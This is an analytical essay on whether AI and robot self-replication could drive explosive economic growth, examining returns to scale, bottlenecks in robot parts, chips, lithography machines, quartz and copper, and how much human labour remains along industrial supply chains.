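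The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* challenges the emphasis on physical quantities. As people get richer, they spend more on goods that are valuable for their weight, such as medical devices. Explosive growth might therefore consist mostly of more elaborate hospitals, with few extra houses or aeroplanes. Such goods may be difficult to make because of the research, design and coordination they require, all of which AI could speed up without many robots.

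Under this argument, GDP could grow rapidly without an industrial explosion. But the essay also points out that expensive equipment depends on a lot of skilled labour, which is a problem for Binder's loop. To copy a lithography machine, the loop has to make its parts and also automate the work of the people who design, adjust and repair it.

### Whether past automation is a guide

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects much faster automation. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly on when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, while the slower of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios implies the 2040s or later.

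Earlier machines did one job each. A combine harvester did not help anyone automate welding, so each task required its own invention, and the last few could take decades. A system that can learn many jobs might break this pattern by automating the remaining tasks at almost the same time. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect.

That is a good reason not to treat 2 percent a year as a law, but it's much weaker evidence for any particular date. The Bayesian Investor blog cites research on robot dexterity to argue that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, and says robotics now mainly needs ordinary hardware engineering. But a robot that can fold a shirt may be far from able to maintain a blast furnace. Human labour is also only one kind of weak link. The blog itself predicts limits on growth after 2030, but mostly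 from inputs such as energy.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that growth would be uneven even if automation proceeded at a steady pace. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling on output fourfold, as does going from 90 to 95 percent or from 95 to 97.5 percent. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few, so growth can look disappointing for years and then accelerate sharply.

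Erdil and Besiroglu also find that incomplete automation could be enough for growth of at least 30 percent a year, which they call explosive. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, automation eventually raises output 100-fold. Growth would be explosive if that increase were spread evenly over less than about 18 years. But if people keep a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity is a third, output rises only eightfold, which they accept could well prevent explosive growth.

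These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of machine work for the automated tasks. If machines could supply only nine times as much work as people do now, the gain would be at most tenfold, even with full automation. A replication loop would first have to build all those machines. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider this argument weaker than their case based on machines fully substituting for labour. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

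### Exact constant returns

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in response that such forecasts depend on one parameter having an exact value. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, output is proportional to K^x, where *K* is everything that investment can produce. Growth can continue at the same rate indefinitely if *x* is exactly one, which gives constant returns, but if *x* is even slightly lower, returns diminish and growth without new technology eventually stops.

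Erdil and Besiroglu answer that new ideas can make up the difference. If a larger economy does more research, growth accelerates as long as *x* plus the return on research exceeds one. They use a return of 0.32, based on American productivity data, so *x* needs to exceed only about 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the return would stay this high as AI researchers multiply, and expects it to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough.

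But a loop can grow for a long time without research even when *x* is below one. The table shows the two-good economy at several values of *x*, assuming no new technology and that all output is reinvested.

| *x* | Growth rate after ten doublings of machinery | Machinery when growth stops, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Never stops |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 10 trillion |
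| 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.4 million |
| 0.68 | Already stopped | 110 |

Endless growth does require exactly constant returns, as critics say, but over ten doublings a loop with *x* at 0.95 behaves much like one with *x* at 1. One is a natural starting point because an exact copy of an industry should produce as much as the original. *x* falls below one only if something in the industry can't be copied, such as good ore or a skilled technician.

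The more serious problem is that *x* may not stay constant. If the elasticity is below one, *x* falls as machinery accumulates. In the earlier example, with 95 percent automation and an elasticity of 0.5, the equivalent of *x* is 0.97 when there are 10 units of machinery per worker, 0.78 at 100, and 0.27 at 1,000. Erdil and Besiroglu are partly reassured by estimates of today's returns to scale, which are well above 0.68. But an economist who measured returns at 10 units per worker would find them almost constant, even though output was only about five doublings from its ceiling.

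## Parts and materials that are slow to expand

Data on a whole economy rarely show which input a replication loop would run short of first. Finding out requires checking how much of each likely candidate the world makes, how long it takes to increase production, and what could replace it.

### Robot components

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly production of each robot component by the number that one robot needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, for example, and a humanoid uses six in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, so the supply could equip 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal gearboxes, which are common in elbows, because manufacturers make about 2 million a year and a humanoid needs four.

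The table compares these ceilings with the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. Encoders measure joint angles, and roller screws turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

| Component | Humanoids a year that world supply could equip | Headroom | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 63 | 6.0 |
| High-resolution encoders, torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 78 | 6.3 |
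| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 | 6.6 |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 | 156 | 7.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 234 | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 | 8.2 |

These ceilings are too high if other industries keep buying the same parts. But manufacturers publish little about their output, so the figures for screws, sensors and motors are probably too low.

The total supply of bearings and cameras is far from limiting humanoid production. The world makes tens of billions of bearings and 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras. Current humanoid production could double about 16 times before it needed them all. But a count of all bearings, like a broad row in an input-output table, groups together products that aren't interchangeable. The thin bearing that flexes inside a strain wave gear, for example, is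 a speciality product that skateboard bearings can't replace.

Redesigning robots to avoid one scarce part achieves little, because the ceilings set by different parts are close together. Eliminating reducers from a humanoid would raise the ceiling only 2.5-fold, since encoders and torque sensors would run short next. New designs could also need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers follow, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A tripling would cut the headroom from about 30 to 10, a loss of 1.6 doublings. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouse work doesn't require such hands, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. But robots in a replication loop would also have to wire cabinets and repair machines, which probably takes better hands than moving boxes does.

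Reducers seem more likely to delay expansion than to limit it for long. Making them requires tolerances of micrometres but not clean rooms. At best, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, the 10- to 30-fold expansion that Denain and Rivière consider plausible would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That would require reducer output to double at least once a year, about as fast as the loop.

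Growth this fast has happened before. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold a year before it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, the second of Binder's technical posts, has about 20 million robots at work by the fourth year, which roughly matches what Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

### From quartz to a finished chip

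A chip starts as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it into polysilicon. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon, pull a single large crystal from the melt and slice it into wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds circuits on each wafer in layers, and advanced chips need many layers. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. Other machines then etch the wafer or add material to it, following the pattern.

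The manufacturer then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them. An AI processor shares its package with stacks of memory chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes memory and packaging as no less important than the processor, so more processor fabs won't help if either runs short. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most leading AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative to its advanced packaging with comparable scale or yield.

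The time a wafer spends in the fab is a small obstacle. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 industry estimate of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If a loop's output doubles every year, its output is 23 percent smaller when a 20-week chip is started than when it is finished. The loop can compensate by starting more wafers, but only if it has the machines to process them.

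AI has so far sped up the preparation for chipmaking much more than the manufacturing. *Between Spark and Silicon* reports a 40- to 60-fold speedup in computing the masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. In chip factories, AI has raised equipment throughput by about 3 to 5 percent in selected uses. Even that gain may not produce more chips if a different machine is the bottleneck.

### Machines that only one company makes

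The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

In ASML's EUV machines, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into a plasma that emits the light. ASML's *Our business strategy* puts the rate at 60,000 droplets a second in the latest commercial version. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors made of more than 100 layers. The light source in ASML's first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt, far too little for mass production. According to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*, ASML announced in 2026 that it had reached 1,000 watts. A newcomer would have to repeat much of this development, but could study a working machine.

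ASML also depends on companies that would be hard to replace. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists reliance on a few critical suppliers of single-source components among its main risks. The German optics firm Carl Zeiss is its only supplier of mirrors and lenses. longform.social quotes ASML as acknowledging that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand its capacity. To automate the whole supply chain for advanced chips, robots would therefore have to take over or copy the work of Zeiss as well as ASML and the fabs.

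ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for the standard type at about 65 machines. It plans to raise this by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. If output kept growing by 30 percent a year, it would double every 2.6 years and be 14 times as large after ten years, while a replication loop that doubled every year would have grown 1,024-fold.

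Chipmakers want more machines than this. In October, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to go beyond the 30 percent for 2028. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus) estimates that TSMC could get 38 machines in 2027 but wants about 45.

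None of this shows how fast EUV production could grow if the whole economy depended on it, because ASML has to pay for expansion years before it knows whether orders will last, in an industry known for booms and slumps. ASML also aims to build and test each machine in 15 or 16 weeks, down from about 22 until recently, partly by testing less and using clean-room space better, according to The Next Web. Customers still wait more than a year after ordering.

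Chip output can also grow faster than the number of machines. ASML plans for a standard EUV machine to process at least 330 wafers an hour at the start of the next decade, up from about 220 today. Upgrades can bring some of that improvement to machines already in use. However, a one-time gain of 50 percent is only about 0.6 of a doubling.

### Older chips

Most of the chips in a robot or a factory don't need EUV. Chips that manage power or control vehicles and industrial equipment come from older production lines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV prints features down to about 30 nanometres, compared with 13 for standard EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. DUV machines are easier to get than EUV machines. ASML can make about 130 of the most capable kind of DUV machine in 2026, and it names Canon and Nikon as its main DUV competitors.

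DUV machines can also print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, though this adds steps. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) recommends that designers of new processors use the older processes called 7 and 12 nanometres, because several manufacturers have ample capacity for them. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV. It performs roughly a third as many low-precision calculations per second as the H100, the chip in Binder's server. A loop without EUV machines could therefore still run capable AI, but it would need about three times as many processors and more electricity, and it would still need a supply of memory and packaging.

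### Would chips limit the loop?

One reader of Binder's first post objected that advanced chip production could become a bottleneck. Chipmaking is very complex and new capacity takes a long time to build, so even a huge increase in spending might not double output every year. The reader thought the limit might come after the fourth doubling rather than the first, and still expected rapid growth overall.

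Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital a loop needs, even at pessimistic costs, and that an industry can compensate for long lead times by building more. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and chip output has to double every year. Companies then have to start eight fabs for each one they finish. If they spread the spending on each fab evenly over the three years, they spend 3.4 times as much at any moment as they would if fabs took no time to build. An economy can afford that if the industry uses a few percent of its capital.

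This answer works for a loop already growing steadily, but when growth begins, nobody will have started building the extra fabs three years earlier. For the first few years, the loop will have only the fabs already in operation or under construction. Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail and said that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. The Nexperia shortage showed that an input's small share of costs is weak evidence that it can't hold up production.

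How much computing each robot needs matters more than the share of capital. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, estimates that it takes 3.5 EUV machines to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year. About 700 machines would exist by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year. At Binder's 12 kilowatts per server, that is about 17 million servers. If each robot needs as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, each server could control about 30 robots, so one year's chips would be enough for 500 million robots.

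In Binder's model, there are hundreds of millions of robots in the eighth year. On the central estimate, then, advanced chips would not limit the loop during its first several doublings, even if ASML's output stopped growing in 2030. But this assumes that robots get all the chips made on EUV machines, and most of those machines now make chips for data centres, phones and computers. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a robot needs 100 times as much computing, and a year's production would be enough for only 5 million robots. The number of robots in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year, so chips would limit growth early. Binder accepts that a computing requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

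Two other analyses find limits on chip production that depend on a shortage of people. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled staff as the bottleneck over the next decade, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* treats ASML's output as a strong constraint even if AI makes engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but it assumes there are no humanoid robots. In a replication loop, robots could help build lithography machines, so this constraint would last only until they learned how.

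### High-purity quartz

Some materials come from very few places. Crystal growers melt polysilicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the crucible can spoil the crystal. The Machine Behind AI, a website on the AI supply chain, estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the world's semiconductor-grade quartz comes from two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and reports no other deposit of comparable purity. Hurricane Helene stopped both mines in September 2024, but they resumed production within weeks, before the interruption had much effect on chipmaking.

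If Spruce Pine closed for good, other suppliers could cover only 10 to 30 percent of current demand at first. Even if the mines stayed open, they could be too small for a growing loop. If Spruce Pine's output stayed constant, the other suppliers would have to expand from that 10 to 30 percent share by between 4- and 11-fold for total supply to double.

Synthetic quartz could replace mined quartz, however. Silicon and oxygen are the two most common elements in the Earth's crust, and chemical companies already make very pure synthetic quartz for other uses, at a higher price. Crucibles account for a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could afford to pay several times as much. A shortage could be serious if it came as a surprise, but it would hold up a loop only for as long as it took to build the synthetic plants and qualify the new crucibles.

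### Falling ore grades

Mining uses up the best ore deposits first. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. When the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Smelting costs don't change, because mills concentrate the ore to a standard grade first. In Chile, the average grade fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013, while copper mines' energy use rose by 46 percent.

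The table gives Binder's estimates of what would happen if copper use grew in proportion to the economy.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the next ore to be mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is close to a more serious barrier, at a grade of roughly 0.1 percent. Below that, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

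Above that barrier, poorer ore hardly affects the growth rate. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.751 a year, and the doubling time of ten and a half months would increase by about two weeks.

The amount of copper in the ground may limit growth more than its cost does. Companies have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy ten times as large, with the same amount of copper per unit of capital, would need another 7.2 billion tonnes. Remaining resources, including undiscovered deposits, are estimated at only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Without substitution or better recovery, copper would limit the economy to about eight times its present size, or three doublings.

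Opening mines fast enough would also be hard. Doubling the world's stock of copper in one year would take 35 times the copper that mines now produce annually. A replication loop would start with much less copper, so it would need an increase that large only after a few doublings. A new copper mine commonly takes more than ten years from discovery to production. Much of that time goes to exploration, permits and financing, which robots would not necessarily speed up.

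Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so the limit is the energy for smelting, roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Smelting enough aluminium to replace all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year, at half the weight, would take about 170 terawatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the world's annual electricity. The three-doubling limit therefore applies to an economy that keeps using copper where aluminium would work.

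### Stockpiles, redesign and cruder substitutes

A stockpile can keep a loop growing while engineers work on a replacement for a scarce part. Suppose a loop doubles every year and has just begun to use the whole of a part's fixed yearly supply. A stockpile equal to about half a year's supply would allow one more doubling, 2.3 years' supply would allow two, and 7.1 years' supply would allow three. Once the stockpile is empty, output falls back to what the yearly supply can support. After three extra doublings, it would fall by seven-eighths. A stockpile is useful only if the replacement will be ready in time. Stockpiling suits chips better than copper because chips are small and valuable.

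In Binder's second post, salvaging materials from existing buildings and machines speeds up the first doubling of energy production by at most a few months, even with unrealistically high recovery. Most equipment is already producing things that people need, and much of the rest of the capital stock is housing.

A shortage often limits only one way of doing a job. For example, one type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. Mines produce only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, so a year's entire supply would equip fewer than 20 gigawatts. But alkaline electrolysers use no iridium, so a loop that needed more hydrogen could build those instead.

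Other substitutes perform much worse. The strongest motor magnets need dysprosium, a rare earth, to keep working at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them have to be larger and heavier. This may not matter in a conveyor belt bolted to the floor, but it does in a robot's arm, where each joint has to lift the motors beyond it. A loop could save its dysprosium for the arms. It could also mine more, since the obstacle is cost. Dysprosium makes up a small part of rare-earth ore, so producers would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as they wanted and store or discard the surplus.

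Designers can apply the same approach to whole robots. Denain and Rivière think that making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would probably require stripped-down designs without highly dexterous hands. Robots on wheels also don't need the reducers used in legs, and manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. But simpler robots can do fewer jobs, so using them to relieve a gear shortage could leave more tasks for people.

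Even a substitute that engineers understand well takes time to produce in quantity. During the Second World War, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Production grew 4.65-fold a year, but the effort still took four years, despite government money and wartime urgency. A loop that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. If replacing some material took a similar effort, the work would have to begin when the loop was using only about 6 percent of the supply, to finish before demand outgrew it.

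## Where human labour is used along the supply chain

Most of the people who help make a robot today do not work on its assembly. They mine ore, drive trucks, wire factories and repair the machines that cut its gears. How soon unautomated work would limit robot self-replication depends on which of these jobs robots cannot do and how many people each job needs.

### Direct and embodied labour

*Direct labour* is the work of people in the plant that makes the finished product. *Embodied labour* is the work of everyone upstream, including the people who made the plant's inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and the machines that wore out in production. Payrolls record direct labour, while embodied labour can be calculated from an input-output table.

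The two-good economy of metal and machines shows how. Suppose a unit of metal takes one worker for a year in the metal plant, and a machine takes three workers in the machine shop. By the earlier recipes, each unit of metal uses up 0.2 units of metal and wears out 0.2 machines. Each machine uses 0.4 units of metal, 0.1 machines as parts and another 0.1 through wear. If *m* is all the labour behind a unit of metal and *k* all the labour behind a machine, then:

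m = 1 + 0.2m + 0.2k

k = 3 + 0.4m + 0.2k

The solution is m = 2.5 and k = 5. A machine therefore takes three units of direct labour and two of embodied labour. For metal, embodied labour exceeds direct labour, mainly because making metal wears out machines that take a lot of labour to build. For hundreds of industries, the same calculation is t = l(I − A − D)⁻¹, where *l* lists the direct labour per unit of output, *t* lists the total, and *A* and *D* are the tables of inputs and wear from the growth calculation.

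The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* shows how many jobs $1 million of each industry's production supports, directly and indirectly. The Bureau withdrew the tables in February 2026 because of an error in the data, and planned to publish new ones with its next projections. *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, a brief from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, builds on older versions of the tables.

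The Bureau's tables leave out wear, so the brief adds the workers who replace worn-out buildings and equipment. It assumes that 40 percent of replacement spending goes to buildings and 60 percent to equipment. It also treats all the income of an industry's owners as the cost of replacing capital. This probably overstates the embodied labour, since some of that income is profit.

### From the mine to the repair shop

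The table gives figures from the Economic Policy Institute's *Appendix Table A2* for $1 million of final demand, but leaves out the jobs that workers support by spending their wages, because robots don't buy consumer goods such as restaurant meals.

| Industry | Direct jobs | Upstream jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Metal ore mining | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Basic chemicals | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Iron and steel mills | 0.8 | 5.0 |
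| Foundries | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Chips and other electronic components | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Metalworking machinery | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Car and truck assembly | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Construction | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Trucking | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Repair of industrial machinery | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Final assembly accounts for only about a tenth of the labour in a car. If robots took over every job in the assembly plants, about nine-tenths of the work would remain, in parts factories, mills, warehouses and building sites. Some of these upstream jobs, such as accounting, would not matter to a self-replication loop, because AI could do them without a robot.

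Steel mills and chemical plants need few people because material flows through large equipment in a continuous or repetitive process. Foundries also work with molten metal but employ five times as many people per dollar. This is partly because each casting comes out slightly different and somebody has to grind off the excess metal, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, a newsletter article on industrial robots.

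More recent data give a similar order. Dividing each industry's 2025 employment by its output, both from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 0.8 jobs per $1 million of output in steel mills and vehicle assembly, 1.7 in metal ore mining, 2.7 in chips and components, 3.9 in trucking, 4.8 in construction and 7.1 in machine shops. Machine shops often make small batches of many different parts, so they do much more setup per part than car factories.

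The number of workers has also fallen at some stages of the supply chain but not at others. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that mining jobs fell by 25 percent between 2015 and 2025, while construction jobs rose by 28 percent. With the agency's output data, these figures imply that output per employee rose by about 52 percent in mining, which includes oil and gas, and fell by about 8 percent in construction and 4 percent in manufacturing. Part of the gain in mining followed the oil-price collapse after 2014. In *Beyond chatbots* (2025), written for the business school IMD, the computer scientist Toby Walsh reports that automation cut the usual crew at an oil well from 20 people to five.

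### Ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière use factory floor space to estimate the labour needed to make ten million humanoids a year. Production at that scale would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take 40,000 people, at 2,000 per plant. Operating them would take another 40,000 if they were staffed like battery factories, or 80,000 to 120,000 if staffed like car factories. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so new staff could train during the year or so that construction takes.

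The operating figure could easily be too low. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory. The same density across 110 million square feet would mean about 790,000 people. Denain and Rivière note that scaling up RoboFab's density ignores economies of scale, a reasonable caveat for such a small plant. But American vehicle assembly plants are very large and still employ 286,000 people to build roughly ten million vehicles a year.

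All these figures leave out the supply chain. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, ten million humanoids would cost $300 billion. If they required as much labour per dollar as cars do in the Economic Policy Institute's table, making them would take about 150,000 direct workers and 1.4 million upstream, or one worker for a year for every six or seven robots. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, it would do as much work as was needed to make it in about two weeks of operation.

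People could therefore build a large first generation of capable robots without much strain on the workforce. But robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing version of Binder's economy, and the rest of the loop would need far more people if robots could not staff it. The next table estimates where those people would work, for the six largest industries listed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each estimate is the industry's output share in that paper multiplied by today's direct jobs per dollar. Adding up the direct labour in every industry is the simplest method, because a loop that reinvests everything has no final buyer to trace the labour back from.

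| Industry | Share of output at maximum growth | Employees per $1 million of output, 2025 | Share of the six industries' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 19.5% | 4.8 | 43% |
| Machinery | 17.1% | 3.5 | 27% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4% | 4.6 | 14% |
| Electronics | 6.4% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Primary metals | 6.7% | 1.5 | 5% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 6.2% | 1.5 | 4% |

Construction and machinery would account for about 70 percent of the jobs. The construction figure is probably an underestimate, because many builders are self-employed and the Bureau counts self-employed workers separately. Metal production would account for only 5 percent of the jobs, although it uses large amounts of ore and energy.

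### Binder's breakdown by task

In July 2026 Binder broke the work of this self-expanding economy down into individual activities, which industry headcounts don't show. Binder started with the same American input-output tables and converted the fastest-growing mix of industries into a list of occupations. Binder then used O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, to split the occupations into activities such as inspecting parts or repairing pumps. Each activity was weighted by the number of people who perform it, and Binder sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

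| Kind of work | Share of tasks | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work no longer needed | about 53% | AI without a body, or nothing |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and an AI driver |
| Perception, such as reading gauges and measuring parts | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | about 17% | Robot arms and simple hands |
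| Manual work in the field | about 11% | Mobile, weatherproof machines |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots |

The last three rows add up to the 33 percent of tasks that need movement and dexterity. Binder puts 50 percent of this manual work in factories, 32 percent outdoors and 18 percent in installation, maintenance and repair.

The remote share is large, even in heavy industry, because a plant generates a lot of scheduling, ordering and record-keeping. Binder finds most of this work undemanding. The remote jobs require bachelor's degrees somewhat less often than US jobs as a whole, and graduate degrees far less often. Some driving is already automated. Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, and Komatsu and Caterpillar sell self-driving haul trucks for mines. Walsh reports that Rio Tinto's driverless trucks displaced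 100 drivers at one mine, and that the company placed all of them in other jobs.

### How far to trust the shares

The 33 percent is a share of tasks, which may differ a lot from the share of working hours. For example, O*NET might list three activities for a technician: writing reports, checking gauges and repairing pumps. The job would count as one-third manual by number of activities, even if the technician spent six hours of an eight-hour day repairing pumps.

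The sorting also relies on judgement, and some activities combine several kinds of work. Measuring a part is perceptual, but somebody may first have to fetch the part, wipe off the oil and clamp it in place. Gao and Huang (2026) used AI agents, calibrated with 31 experts, to divide 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight per activity. They then scored types of action from 0 to 1 on an index of automation. Physical work with tools averaged 0.054, and planning and design averaged 0.499. The scores support Binder's separation of manual from desk work, though they can't confirm the 33 percent. The breakdown also shows that a single entry in Binder's list can contain many steps.

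A job that can be done partly from elsewhere may still need someone on site. A foreman might be able to do most of the day's paperwork from anywhere but still have to walk over when a crane gets stuck. Automating half of each foreman's job would reduce the number of foremen only if the employer could give the remaining halves of two jobs to one person.

Binder's figures are also limited because they reflect average American practice. They combine new steel mills with ones that have been running for 60 years, which need different staff. The United States also imports many of the goods a closed loop would have to make, so the data may underrepresent some of the occupations the loop would need. Averages also obscure the few people a process depends on, such as the technicians who keep one kind of chipmaking machine running.

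Most of these problems could make the shares either too high or too low. Even fairly large errors would not change the broad pattern, which is that much of the work in heavy industry is not manual, and the manual work is split between factories and less controlled places.

### What happens in a lights-out plant

"Lights-out" plants, which run for long periods with nobody on the production floor, are the best evidence of how much factory work machines can already do. The usual example is FANUC, a Japanese industrial robot maker whose predecessor announced in 1980 a factory where robots would build robots. Walsh describes a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots since 2001 without lights, heat or human supervision.

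FANUC itself describes its automation more modestly. Its most automated plants make components. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, robots do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting in one building that makes robot controller cabinets. *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant that handles motor shafts and flanges automatically from raw material to shipping.

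People do more of the work where FANUC assembles larger products. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes workers and robots building machine-tool spindles side by side, and jointly assembling the heavy parts of moulding and wire-cutting machines. In the robot factory, machines carry finished robots to a test area and test them. The machining plants can run unattended "for long hours, including nights and weekends", which suggests that people come in on weekdays.

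FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes one of these plants in more detail. The plant opened in 2018 and makes parts for robots. Robots pick raw castings out of bins, load them into machine tools, and trim and clean the finished parts. Driverless carts link the stages. When a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of waiting for someone to help. Visual inspection and checking screws remain difficult to automate. People still work in the building, and the company controls its temperature to protect them from heatstroke.

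The trade magazine Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, but that people are essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. How long a line runs unattended is a poor measure of the labour saved, because a line that runs alone all weekend may need a full crew on Monday to change tools, clear scrap and load material.

These plants also work because the task hardly changes. Policy Gradients notes that robots at FANUC and in Xiaomi's phone factories repeat fixed motions, and that people have to reprogram them whenever the process changes. Most industrial robots cost more to install and set up than to buy. Capable AI could take over much of this programming, as well as supervision and visual inspection. People would then mainly fit heavy parts and do maintenance.

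In a chip fab, machines carry wafers from one process to the next in sealed containers, because people would contaminate or damage them. Hardly anyone in a modern fab touches the product, but technicians and engineers maintain the equipment, adjust the processes and trace the causes of defects. The Economic Policy Institute gives a figure of 3.0 direct jobs per $1 million for the category that includes chips, nearly four times the figure for steel mills. The category also includes circuit boards and connectors, which can involve more assembly by hand, so the figure is only a rough guide to fabs. But it fits the finding by Negele and colleagues that the need for skilled staff limits how fast chip production can expand.

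### Construction

Construction is the largest employer in the growth mix, and its work varies more from site to site than factory work does. Binder expects a robot economy to reduce this variety by repeating a few factory and power plant designs on flat sites with good transport.

Machines already do much of the early construction work. Excavators level the ground, pumps deliver concrete, and cranes lift steel frames cut and drilled in a workshop. People still join buried pipes and cables, tie steel reinforcing bars together, and guide hanging beams into place and bolt them. Binder considers this work coarse enough for robots, because the pieces are large and machines can supply the force. No general construction robot is on sale, which Binder attributes to the lack of an AI able to control one. This is plausible, but Binder did not check task by task which ones machines have done.

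The shell of a building also accounts for a minority of the labour. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics data, specialist trades employ 5.2 million of the 8.3 million people on construction payrolls. Electrical contractors employ 1.1 million, and plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors another 1.3 million. Contractors who pour concrete foundations and structures employ 250,000. Many electricians and plumbers work on houses, which a growing loop would not need to build. But a chip plant or chemical works contains far more wiring and pipework than a house, so these trades might account for no less of the loop's labour.

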